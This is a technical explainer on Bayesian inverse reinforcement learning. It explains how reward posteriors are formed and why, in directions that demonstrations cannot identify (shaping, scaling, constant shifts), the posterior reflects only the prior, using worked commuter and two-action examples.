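# Reward posteriors in directions that demonstrations cannot identify

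## How does Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning infer a reward?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals from its behavior. An observer watches a person, animal or machine act in a known environment and looks for a reward function (a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action) that would explain what the agent did. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning returns a probability distribution over all the candidate functions, called the reward posterior, so that users can see how much uncertainty remains. Some aspects of a reward, however, do not affect behavior. For these aspects, the posterior reflects only the assumptions the observer began with, and nothing in the output distinguishes these aspects from the ones that the behavior did inform.

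Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, stated the problem in its modern form as determining the reward function an agent is optimizing, given measurements of its behavior over time, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Control engineers had worked on essentially the same problem since Kalman's work in 1964, under the name inverse optimal control, according to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026). That paper lists robotics, autonomous driving and route planning in Google Maps among the applications so far, though most of that work estimates a single reward without representing the uncertainty about it.

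### Rewards, policies and Q-values

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function R, and a discount factor gamma between 0 and 1. A reward received t steps from now is multiplied by gamma to the power t. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

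In a variant of an example from Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a commuter chooses between two train routes. The states are the home station, an interchange and the office. The direct train takes 50 minutes, and the other route takes two 20-minute legs with a change between them. Each ten minutes of travel earns a reward of −1, so the direct train earns −5 and each short leg −2. The commuter's dislike of changing trains is w, measured in the same units. The observer knows the timetable but not w.

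A policy is a rule that gives the commuter's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of all reward from there on. A Q-value is the same sum with the first action fixed: take action a in state s, then follow the policy. Most of the theory uses the optimal Q-value, which assumes the best possible policy after that first action and satisfies the Bellman equation

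$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right].$$

With gamma at 0.9, boarding the direct train has an optimal Q-value of −5. Boarding the connecting train has an optimal Q-value of −2 + 0.9 × (−2 − w) = −3.8 − 0.9w. For a commuter who does not mind changing (w = 0), this is −3.8, so the connecting train is better. For a commuter who finds a change as bad as 20 extra minutes (w = 2), it is −5.6, so the direct train is better.

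### Three models of the demonstrator

To infer a reward from the demonstrator's choices, the observer needs a behavior model, which is an assumed rule for how those choices depend on the reward. Skalse and Abate consider three such models standard.

Under the optimal model, the demonstrator takes only actions with the highest optimal Q-value. The model is simple, but a single mistake has probability zero under the true reward, which rules that reward out.

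The Boltzmann model allows mistakes but makes costly ones rare. The demonstrator picks each action with probability

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s,b))},$$

where the sum runs over every action b available in the state. The rationality coefficient beta sets how reliably the demonstrator picks better actions. At beta = 0 the choice is random, and as beta grows the behavior approaches the optimal model.

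The soft-optimal model, which papers usually call maximal causal entropy, has the demonstrator maximize reward plus a bonus for keeping the policy random. The choice rule looks the same, but a "soft" Q-value replaces the optimal one:

$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \frac{\gamma}{\beta} \log \sum_{b} \exp(\beta\, Q_{\text{soft}}(s',b))\right].$$

The logarithm of the sum replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation. It is larger than the maximum, and the difference is greatest in states where several actions are nearly as good as the best one, so this demonstrator tends to favor plans in which mistakes do little harm. Skalse and Abate's traveler may prefer a direct train for that reason, even if a route with connections would be slightly faster for someone who never misses one. A Boltzmann demonstrator also makes mistakes, but it evaluates each action as though it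 would make none afterward.

Skalse and Abate point out that human behavior departs from all three behavior models in known ways, such as how people discount the future and treat risk. Every reward posterior is therefore conditional on a behavior model that is wrong to some degree.

### From a prior to a posterior

Suppose the observer has a set D of demonstrations, each a state paired with the action the demonstrator took there. The likelihood of a reward is the probability that a demonstrator with that reward would have produced those actions. Under the Boltzmann model, with choices independent of one another once the reward is fixed, it is a product of one fraction per observed choice:

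$$P(D \mid R) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*(s_i,a_i))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\beta\, Q^*(s_i,b))}.$$

The Q-values depend on the candidate reward R, so they must be computed separately for each candidate. The demonstrations also include the environment's random transitions. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) shows that the transition probabilities cancel from the posterior because they do not depend on the reward.

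The denominator depends on the reward, and it makes the likelihood depend only on differences between the Q-values of actions available in the same state. Without it, a candidate reward could gain likelihood by raising the Q-values of all actions together.

The observer also needs a prior, a probability distribution over rewards that holds before any demonstration. Bayes' rule combines the two:

$$P(R \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid R)\,P(R)}{\int P(D \mid R')\,P(R')\,dR'}.$$

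The result is the posterior. The integral underneath adds up the numerator over all candidate rewards, which makes the probabilities sum to one.

In the commuter example, suppose the observer considers just two rewards, w = 0 and w = 2, gives each a prior probability of one half, and sets beta to 1. On Monday the commuter takes the direct train, a choice that has probability 0.23 if w = 0 and 0.65 if w = 2. The observer multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides both products by their sum, which raises the probability of w = 2 from 50% to 74%. Monday's posterior becomes Tuesday's prior. After five direct trips in a row, the probability of w = 2 is 99.4%, and a connecting trip on the sixth day lowers it only to 98.7%. Under the optimal model, the same six days would rule out both candidates, since neither reward makes both routes best.

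### The 2007 proposal and its priors

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to treat the expert's actions as evidence that updates a prior over rewards. They used a Boltzmann-type likelihood. Unlike earlier work, their method did not require the expert's complete policy or assume that the expert was infallible. It did assume that the expert was always trying to maximize reward rather than explore, and that the expert's policy did not change over time.

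They write the denominator of the likelihood as a constant Z, which they then include in the posterior's normalizing constant. But Z stands for a sum that changes with the reward. Later papers, including Bajgar and colleagues (2024), write out the sum.

Ramachandran and Amir made reward a function of the state alone. They drew each state's reward independently from one of four distributions when the observer knew nothing more specific.

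| Prior on each state's reward | Shape | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Constant between −Rmax and Rmax, zero outside | An observer who knows only a bound on the rewards |
| Gaussian | Bell curve around zero | Problems where most states have negligible reward |
| Laplace | Sharp peak at zero, heavier tails | The same problems |
| Beta | High at both ends of the range, low in the middle | Planning problems with a few valuable goal states |

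If the observer does not want to set a bound on the rewards, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning also allows a flat prior over all real numbers, which is not a proper probability distribution because its total is infinite.

The choice of prior affects the inferred reward. In a test on simulated adventure games, where an agent collects treasure and avoids guards, Ramachandran and Amir replaced the independent priors with one that ties together the rewards of neighboring states, and the inferred rewards came significantly closer to the true ones. Methods that return a single reward also depend on a prior. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, for a fully known optimal policy, an algorithm Ng and Russell published in 2000 returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015), Choi and Kim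 later showed that most non-Bayesian algorithms then in use each have their own implicit prior.

### Reading and computing the posterior

A credible interval summarizes the posterior for one quantity. If the 95% credible interval for w runs from 0.5 to 3, the posterior puts 95% of its probability on values in that range. The interval depends on the demonstrations, the prior and the behavior model, and its width alone does not show which of them produced it.

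Except in a few special cases, nobody can compute the reward posterior exactly, because the integral in Bayes' rule runs over every possible reward. Researchers commonly deal with this in two ways.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples from the posterior by a guided random walk. At each step, the algorithm proposes a new reward and moves to it with a probability that depends on the ratio of the posterior densities at the new and current rewards. The normalizing integral cancels in this ratio, so the algorithm never has to compute it. If the chain runs long enough, it visits each region of reward space in proportion to its posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir built such a sampler, PolicyWalk, for their model. Most of the computation goes into the Q-values, because a sampler that walks through rewards may have to solve a planning problem at each step. Bajgar and colleagues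 (2024) avoid this by walking through Q-values instead and using the Bellman equation to calculate the reward from them, which takes little computation.

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimization. The analyst chooses a family of simple distributions, such as Gaussians, and searches for the member closest to the posterior, usually as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. According to Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016) in *Variational Inference*, the method is generally faster than MCMC, but it lacks the guarantee of eventually exact samples and tends to understate the posterior's variance. Chan and van der Schaar (2021) applied it to reward inference in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with medical records as one application.

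### Many rewards, one behavior

Even an exact posterior does not remove the problem that many reward functions make the observed policy optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this degeneracy. A reward of zero everywhere is the extreme case, since it makes every policy optimal. They used a heuristic to pick a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. Chan and van der Schaar object that such rules may discard the true reward because it lacks some convenient property.

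Ramachandran and Amir motivated their use of probabilities with a small example in which several rewards explain the same policy. In an MDP with four states, the expert's action in state 1 leads back to state 1 with probability 0.4 and to states 2 and 3 with probability 0.3 each. A high reward in any one of these three states would explain the expert's policy. A distribution over rewards can represent all three explanations, but it does not by itself give a reason to prefer one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues stress in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that several rewards often fit equally well even with infinite data.

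A posterior can therefore be wide because there are too few demonstrations or because the problem is underspecified however many there are. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) list these causes separately. The commuter example can illustrate both. Suppose w can now take any value, with a broad flat prior, and its true value is 2. A 95% credible interval for w would typically span about half an hour of travel time after ten trips and about three minutes after a thousand.

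Suppose the commuter also enjoys a coffee on the home platform, worth an unknown amount c. The coffee comes before either train, so it adds c to both Q-values. The factor exp(βc) then appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, so it cancels. A change in c is an unidentified direction, meaning a change to the reward that leaves the probability of every possible demonstration the same. If the prior treats c and w as independent, the observer's credible interval for c is the same after a thousand trips as it was before the first.

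## Which changes to a reward leave behavior the same?

The coffee on the home platform is one example from a large family of reward changes that do not affect behavior. Skalse and colleagues identified the whole family for each of the three behavior models, proving that every change in it preserves the demonstrator's behavior and that no other change does. An observer with unlimited demonstrations, a known environment and the right behavior model can therefore learn the reward only up to these changes.

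Skalse and colleagues let the reward R(s, a, s′) depend on the state, the action and the next state. The main changes are:

- *Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- A *constant shift* adds the same number to the reward of every step.
- *Potential shaping* adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition. The potential Φ can be any function of the state, except that it must be zero in terminal states, where an episode ends.
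- *Redistribution over next states* raises the reward for some outcomes of an action and lowers it for others, so that the action's expected reward stays the same.
- *Changes on unreachable transitions* alter the rewards of steps that can never happen from the starting states.

| Change to the reward | Optimal | Boltzmann | Soft-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | Same behavior | Different | Different |
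| Constant shift, task never ends | Same | Same | Same |
| Constant shift, episodes can end | Can differ | Can differ | Can differ |
| Potential shaping | Same | Same | Same |
| Redistribution over next states | Same | Same | Same |
| Changes on unreachable transitions | Same | Same | Same |
| Any other change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state | Same | Different | Different |

Behavior stays the same if every possible demonstration keeps its probability, with the environment, discount factor and beta held fixed. Scaling the reward changes the behavior of a Boltzmann or soft-optimal demonstrator unless all actions are equally good in every state, in which case the demonstrator chooses uniformly at random at any scale.

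The optimal column also requires the assumption that the demonstrator sometimes takes each optimal action. The observer can then conclude that an action the demonstrator never takes is worse. Without that assumption, the untaken actions might be just as good, and the observer could not rule out even the all-zero reward.

An optimal demonstrator only shows which action is best. Under the Boltzmann and soft-optimal models, a demonstrator who makes mistakes also reveals how much better one action is than another, because worse mistakes are less frequent.

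### Why shaping does not change choices

According to Skalse and colleagues, Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 and proved that it preserves optimal policies in every MDP. The proof is short. Shaping lowers the optimal Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). To check this, put Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) into the Bellman equation for the shaped reward:

$$\begin{aligned}
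&\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\left(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\right)\right] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right] - \Phi(s) \\
&= Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s).
\end{aligned}$$

The potential of the next state does not depend on the next action, so it moves outside the maximum and cancels. Because the Bellman equation has only one solution, the Q-values of the shaped reward are the original Q-values minus Φ(s). The best action therefore stays the same, and the factor exp(−βΦ(s)) cancels in the Boltzmann formula, just as exp(βc) did for the coffee. The same steps work for the soft Q-value, because subtracting a number from every exponent in a log-sum-exp subtracts that number from the result.

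The coffee is an example of potential shaping, with Φ(home) = −c and a potential of zero elsewhere. In a less obvious case, the interchange has a potential of 10. The first leg of the connecting route then earns −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7 instead of −2. The second leg, which includes the change of trains, earns −12 − w instead of −2 − w. The connecting route's value from home is still 7 + 0.9 × (−12 − w) = −3.8 − 0.9w.

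A commuter with w = 2 and no special liking for the first leg behaves exactly like one with w = 12 who loves the first leg. The demonstrations therefore determined w in the earlier estimate only because the observer had fixed the reward for travel time in advance.

The cancellation also requires the demonstrator to discount exponentially, with the same gamma at every step. People seem to discount closer to hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k. Such an agent can change its mind as time passes, for example by buying a gym membership because it plans to exercise and then preferring to go home. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that demonstrations from agents like this are generally not enough to identify even the correct optimal policy. The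 table therefore overstates how much can be identified from their demonstrations.

### Why nothing else is missing from the list

Suppose the observer knows a Boltzmann demonstrator's policy π exactly. Taking logarithms of the choice probabilities gives the gap between each action and the best one:

$$Q^*(s,a) - \max_b Q^*(s,b) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\max_b \pi(b \mid s)}.$$

A commuter with beta equal to 1 who takes the direct train on about 65% of days must value it about 0.6 above the connecting route, since log(0.65/0.35) is about 0.6.

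If two rewards produce the same policy, they have the same Q-value gaps between actions, so in each state their Q-values differ by the same amount for every action. Shaping one reward with that amount as the potential makes the Q-values identical. The Bellman equation gives each action's expected immediate reward as its Q-value minus the discounted value of what follows, so the expected rewards also match. The two rewards can then differ only in how they distribute that expected reward over next states.

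A train that sometimes runs late illustrates redistribution. Suppose the first leg reaches the interchange on time nine days in ten. A reward of −2 every day has the same expectation as −1 on punctual days and −11 on late ones. All three behavior models use only the expectation, so no number of demonstrations can show how much the commuter hates the late arrivals themselves. Redistribution disappears from the list if the analyst makes the reward a function of the state and action alone, but only because such a reward cannot distinguish late arrivals from punctual ones.

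Demonstrations cannot identify rewards on unreachable transitions, because nobody can observe a choice in a state that never occurs. Boltzmann and soft-optimal demonstrators take every action with some probability, so they eventually visit every state they can reach. An optimal demonstrator may never enter some reachable states, but Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards in those states are still loosely constrained. For example, if an optimal commuter always takes the direct train, the observer learns that w is above 4/3, or about 13 minutes of travel, because below that the connecting route would be better, but every value above 4/3 fits the commuter's choices equally well.

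### Constant shifts depend on whether the task ends

In a task that never ends, adding a constant d to every reward is a special case of shaping. If every state has the same potential k, the shaping term is γk − k, which equals d when k = −d/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, an extra reward of 1 per step raises every Q-value by 10 and does not change any choice.

When episodes can end, the potential must be zero in the terminal state because no reward arrives after the end. A nonzero potential can therefore no longer be the same in every state, and an extra reward per step favors actions that make the episode last longer. Suppose w = 2 and each train ride earns 1 more than before. The direct train's return rises from −5 to −4. The connecting route has two rides, so its return rises from −5.6 to −1 + 0.9 × (−3) = −3.7, which makes it the better choice. A Boltzmann commuter with beta equal to 1 would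 take the direct train on 43% of days instead of 65%.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step also leaves behavior the same if every episode has the same number of steps, because no action can change the episode's length. Whether the data contain any information about the overall level of the reward therefore depends on how episodes end.

### Scale and the rationality coefficient

Scaling a reward by a positive number c multiplies all optimal Q-values by c. An optimal demonstrator's choices do not change, because they depend only on the order of the Q-values. A Boltzmann demonstrator's choices depend on the product of beta and the Q-values, so doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling beta. The same holds for the soft-optimal model. If the observer knows beta, the demonstrations determine the scale of the reward. If not, they determine only the product of beta and the reward,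 and scale becomes another unidentified direction in the joint space of rewards and beta.

Skalse and Abate considered whether some other behavior model could avoid this dependence on scale. They proved that if a policy varies continuously with the reward and does not change when the reward is multiplied by a positive constant, it must be the same policy for every reward. Shrinking any reward toward zero by scaling leaves the policy unchanged, so by continuity it must equal the policy for a reward of zero. The theorem does not apply to the optimal model, which is not continuous because the smallest advantage for one action can change the choice completely.

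### How many numbers remain open

With S states and A actions, a reward that depends on the state and action consists of SA numbers. A policy gives A probabilities in each state, which must sum to one, so it contains only S(A − 1) independent numbers. This leaves S of the reward's numbers free, one per state. With 100 states and 5 actions, even complete knowledge of the demonstrator's policy fixes only 400 of the reward's 500 numbers.

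If the reward can also depend on the next state, it has 100 × 5 × 100 = 50,000 numbers, of which the policy still fixes only 400.

The count applies to the Boltzmann and soft-optimal models when beta is known, the task continues forever, and the demonstrator reaches every state. It does not apply to the optimal model, where a policy with a single best action in each state gives only inequalities between Q-values. These inequalities limit the reward to a region but do not fix any of its 500 numbers.

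For the soft-optimal model, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derived a formula for all the rewards that produce a given policy π. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Then

$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

is a reward that produces π, and every reward that produces π has this form for some choice of v. These are the S free numbers from the count.

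We can check the formula by assuming that v(s) is the soft value of each state, which includes the bonus for randomness. Adding the discounted value of the next state to R(s, a) then gives a soft Q-value of (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s). Multiplying this by β and exponentiating gives π(a | s) exp(βv(s)). The probabilities sum to one, so the sum over actions is exp(βv(s)), which confirms that v(s) is the soft value. Dividing each term by this sum gives back π(a | s).

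The policy contains no information about the value of any state. Cao and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty as separating immediate rewards from future ones, because a demonstrator may choose an action for its immediate reward or for the states it leads to. Demonstrations under a second discount factor, or in a sufficiently different environment, can identify the reward up to a constant.

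The commuter makes three possible train journeys, so there are three rewards to infer. Only one of them involves a real choice, the one between the two trains at home. The policy therefore supplies one number, and two remain open. These three rewards all lead a commuter with beta equal to 1 to take the direct train on about 65% of days:

| Reward | Direct train | First leg | Second leg, with the change | Q-value of direct train | Q-value of connecting route |
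|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time and w = 2 | −5 | −2 | −4 | −5 | −5.6 |
| The same, with a potential of 10 at the interchange | −5 | 7 | −14 | −5 | −5.6 |
| Formula with v = 0 everywhere | −0.44 | −1.04 | 0 | −0.44 | −1.04 |

In the last row, each action's reward is the logarithm of its probability, divided by beta. A commuter with this reward could ignore the future and still make the same choices. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning tacitly assume such a shortsighted demonstrator, which means they treat v in the formula as constant. An algorithm that returns a single reward has to pick some v, and the demonstrations cannot show whether that v is correct.

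### Rewards that depend only on the state

Many papers, including Ramachandran and Amir's, make the reward a function of the state alone. This removes most of the shaping directions, because shaping usually makes the reward depend on the action. Averaged over next states, it adds γE[Φ(s′) | s, a] − Φ(s) to the reward for taking action a in state s. This term is the same for every action available in s only if the expected potential of the next state is too.

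With 100 states and 5 actions, this condition imposes 400 equations on the 100 values of Φ. A constant potential always satisfies them, and in a typical environment nothing else does. The number of free parameters therefore falls from 100 to 1, leaving only the constant shift.

How many directions remain unidentified depends on the environment. If the state includes the weather, and the demonstrator's actions don't affect how the weather changes, then a potential that depends only on the weather meets the condition, because its expected value is the same for every action. The demonstrations therefore cannot show whether the demonstrator likes sunshine. The coffee also remains unidentified under the restriction. It belongs to the home state, where the episode begins and to which no action leads back, so the condition never involves that state's potential. More generally, a reward for things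 the demonstrator cannot influence has no effect on its choices.

Cao and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for recovering rewards that do not depend on the action. Skalse and colleagues caution that the ambiguity is smaller because the reward is assumed to have this form. If the demonstrator's real reward depends on the action or the next state, the analyst has ruled it out before seeing any data.

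### Directions that are almost invisible

In practice, many changes to the reward affect behavior only slightly, a case the discussion so far has left out. A loss measures how badly a candidate reward fits the demonstrations, and the simplest choice is the negative log-likelihood. The more steeply the loss rises as the reward moves away from the best fit in some direction, the better the demonstrations constrain that direction. If the loss stays flat, the direction is unidentified. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, gives the curvature of the loss in every direction.

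Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyze the Hessian for a soft-optimal demonstrator who acts for a fixed number of steps T. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the task is to learn the weights θ. Their loss is the best value any policy could achieve under the candidate reward, including the bonus for randomness, minus the reward the demonstrations collect. This loss is equivalent to the negative log-likelihood with unlimited data, or with finite data if the environment is deterministic. In a random environment, the likelihood can become harder to optimize, but their loss is always convex, so it has no misleading local minima.

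For a change ξ in the weights, they show that the curvature is

$$\xi^\top H\, \xi = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\left[A_\xi(s_t,a_t)^2\right],$$

where H is the Hessian and beta is the rationality coefficient. (Their own beta is its reciprocal.) To compute A_ξ, treat the change as if it were a reward in its own right. A_ξ(s, a) is how much more of that reward the demonstrator can expect after action a than after an average choice in state s. If no action makes any difference to it, as with the coffee, the curvature is zero.

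Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the flat directions of the Hessian are exactly those that demonstrations cannot identify, namely potential shaping and changes to the reward in places the demonstrator never visits. They also prove that these directions are the same at every value of the weights, so an analyst can find them by computing the Hessian at any reward, even one far from the true one.

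Small curvatures do vary with the reward. In the commuter example with w = 2 and beta = 1, the curvature for w is the product of the two choice probabilities and 0.9 squared, or 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.9², which is about 0.185 per trip. The standard error of w after n trips is roughly 1/√(0.185n), or 0.73 after ten trips and 0.073 after a thousand. These standard errors give the earlier intervals of half an hour and three minutes. If w were 10, the commuter would almost never take the connecting route, and each trip would provide less than 1/500 as much information about w.

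A direction can also be weak because the relevant event is rare. Suppose the observer knows w and wants to learn how much the commuter values a window seat. The second leg offers one on one trip in a hundred, and the commuter cannot predict which. Raising the value of the seat by one unit changes the Q-value of the connecting route by 0.009, compared with 0.9 for w. Curvature depends on the square of this effect, so it is 10,000 times smaller for the seat than for w. After a thousand trips, the standard error for the seat's value would still be about 7.3, equivalent to 73 minutes of travel.

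This affects how to read the main theorem of *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which shows that, with enough demonstrations, the squared error in the estimated weights falls as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories. Earlier bounds on the loss itself fell only as 1/√n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that, in deterministic environments where the reward model is correct, no estimator can improve on the new rate by more than logarithmic factors.

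But the theorem measures the error in the Hessian norm,

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta\|_H^2 = (\hat\theta - \theta)^\top H\, (\hat\theta - \theta),$$

which multiplies the squared error in each direction by the curvature there. The norm is a sensible measure of how well the learned reward reproduces the demonstrator's behavior. It is a poor measure of how close the weights are to the true ones. An error of 100 in the value of the window seat counts no more than an error of 1 in w, and an error of any size in the value of the coffee counts as zero.

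The theorem assumes positive curvature in every direction. Where that fails, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggest treating all rewards that differ only along flat directions as one reward. The guarantee then applies to the part of the reward that demonstrations identify, but not to the value of the coffee, for which a Bayesian observer has only the prior.

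## What does the posterior look like where the data carry no information?

The demonstrations left beliefs about the coffee's value c unchanged only because c was independent of w, the commuter's dislike of changing trains, in the prior. Suppose the observer believes instead that people who hate changing trains also tend to value a coffee before they set off. Each journey then changes the estimate of c by changing the estimate of w. Demonstrations can change beliefs about an unidentified direction, but only through dependencies already in the prior.

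### The conditional prior never changes

To prove this, we split the reward into two parts. The identified part, φ, contains the quantities computed from the reward that enough demonstrations would determine. For a Boltzmann or soft-optimal demonstrator with a known beta, φ is the policy, or equivalently the gaps between Q-values. The unidentified part, λ, is the remaining information needed to reconstruct the full reward, such as the free number v(s) for each state in Cao and colleagues' formula.

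Two rewards with the same φ give every possible data set the same probability, so the likelihood is a function of φ alone. The prior always factors as p(φ) p(λ | φ). The second factor is the conditional prior, the distribution of the unidentified part once the identified part is held fixed. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(\varphi,\lambda \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \varphi)\,p(\varphi)}{p(D)}\; p(\lambda \mid \varphi) = p(\varphi \mid D)\; p(\lambda \mid \varphi).$$

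Dividing both sides by p(φ | D) gives p(λ | φ, D) = p(λ | φ). The distribution of λ given φ therefore stays the same as in the prior, whatever the data are and however many there are.

For beliefs about λ alone, average the conditional prior over what remains uncertain about φ:

$$p(\lambda \mid D) = \int p(\lambda \mid \varphi)\; p(\varphi \mid D)\, d\varphi.$$

As demonstrations accumulate, p(φ | D) narrows to the true value φ₀, and the posterior for λ approaches p(λ | φ₀), a conditional distribution the observer chose before seeing any data.

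With a proper prior, Bayes' rule always returns a posterior, even when the data do not identify the parameter. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, trace this point to Lindley, who remarked in 1971 that a lack of identification causes a Bayesian no real difficulty, and to Kadane, who observed in 1974 that identification is a property of the likelihood and is therefore the same for Bayesians and everyone else. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, adds that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because in such models some quantity always has exactly the same distribution before and after the data.

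Poirier also warns that improper priors can produce improper posteriors. A flat prior over all real numbers does this along an unidentified direction. The likelihood is constant there, so the posterior is as flat as the prior and has no credible intervals.

A survey of HIV prevalence in Gustafson (2020), *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, illustrates the theorem with real data. Of 787 people, 699 tested negative, 52 tested positive and 36 had missing results. The shares of negative, positive and missing results make up φ, and λ is the fraction of the missing results that would have been positive. Gustafson's prior for λ is uniform between 0 and 1, and so is the posterior, for any data set. If the survey grew to millions of people with the same proportions, the posterior for prevalence would be close to uniform between 6.6% (no missing result positive) and 11.2% (all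 of them positive).

### One choice between two actions

The smallest reward-learning problem with an unidentified direction has one state and two actions. A demonstrator chooses A or B, receives the reward r_A or r_B, and the episode ends. With beta equal to 1, the Boltzmann model gives

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Only the difference d = r_A − r_B appears, so d is identified. We can use the sum s = r_A + r_B for the unidentified part. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes s but not d, just as the coffee added the same amount to both trains.

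Suppose r_A and r_B have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1. Their difference d = r_A − r_B and sum s = r_A + r_B are then independent, each with variance 2. If the demonstrator picks A 80% of the time, d converges to ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 = 1.386 with unlimited data, while s keeps its prior distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2. Since r_A = (s + d)/2, r_A has a posterior mean of 0.693 and a standard deviation of √2/2 = 0.707.

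| Choices observed | Standard deviation of d | Standard deviation of s | Standard deviation of r_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 1.41 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

Almost all the learning about r_A happens in the first hundred choices. The next 9,900 make the estimate of d ten times more precise but barely improve the estimate of r_A, because its remaining uncertainty comes from the sum.

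Plotted with r_A on one axis and r_B on the other, a prior that is symmetric around the origin can look like a round hill. Unlimited data confine the reward to the line r_A − r_B = 1.386. This line is the feasible set, or what econometricians call the identified set: all the rewards that explain the demonstrator's policy equally well. The posterior is the cross-section of the hill along this line. It peaks at (0.693, −0.693), the point on the line closest to the origin, and falls on both sides at a rate that the prior alone determines.

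Along the line, r_A and r_B rise and fall together. A mean-field approximation cannot represent this because it treats them as independent. A normalization rule that fixed r_B at zero would set r_A to 1.386 and remove all uncertainty about it without any additional evidence.

### Movement without information

Now suppose the observer is less sure about B and gives r_B a prior variance of 4. The data, the likelihood and the limit of d are all the same as before. But the difference and the sum now each have variance 5, and their covariance is Var(r_A) − Var(r_B) = −3. The usual formulas for normal distributions give

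$$\mathbb{E}[s \mid d] = -\tfrac{3}{5}\,d, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(s \mid d) = 5 - \tfrac{3^2}{5} = 3.2.$$

With d at 1.386, the mean of the sum moves from 0 to −0.83 and its variance falls from 5 to 3.2.

The demonstrator prefers A, which could mean that A has a high reward or that B has a low one. The prior for B is looser, so a low reward for B is the more plausible explanation. In the posterior, B accounts for four-fifths of the gap and A for one-fifth, giving rewards of −1.11 for B and 0.28 for A. Their sum is therefore −0.83. If the demonstrator had chosen A only 20% of the time, the sum would have been +0.83.

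Two rewards with sums of −0.83 and 10 fit the choices equally well if both have a difference of 1.386. Yet a plot of the prior and posterior for the sum would show the curve narrowing and shifting, and shifting differently for different demonstrators, just as it would if the choices carried information about the sum.

Under the new prior, Poirier's untouched quantity is 4r_A + r_B instead of the sum. It is uncorrelated with d and has variance 20 both before and after the data. Which quantity is untouched depends on the prior, whereas the unidentified direction, adding the same amount to both rewards, depends only on the likelihood. Looking for quantities whose posterior matches their prior is therefore an unreliable way to find unidentified directions.

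*Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read, 2021) reaches the same conclusion for economic models and recommends a different check, changing the prior to see which results change. Here the difference converges to 1.386 under both priors. The 95% credible interval for r_A is (−0.69, 2.08) under the first prior and (−1.48, 2.03) under the second, and the intervals would remain different however much data we collected.

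Data can change even the probability of an untestable assumption. In the HIV survey, a common shortcut is to assume that results go missing at random, so that the missing results would be positive as often as the observed ones. No data set of this kind can test that assumption. Gustafson gave it a prior probability of 50% and got a posterior probability of 79%. The increase came from an incidental difference between two priors that both look neutral. Without the assumption, the prior made it most likely that about half of the results would be missing, while the prior with the assumption made every share equally likely. Only 4.6% were missing, which was less probable under the first prior, so the probability of the assumption rose. The same could happen to an analyst who compares two families of reward functions that can produce the same policies.

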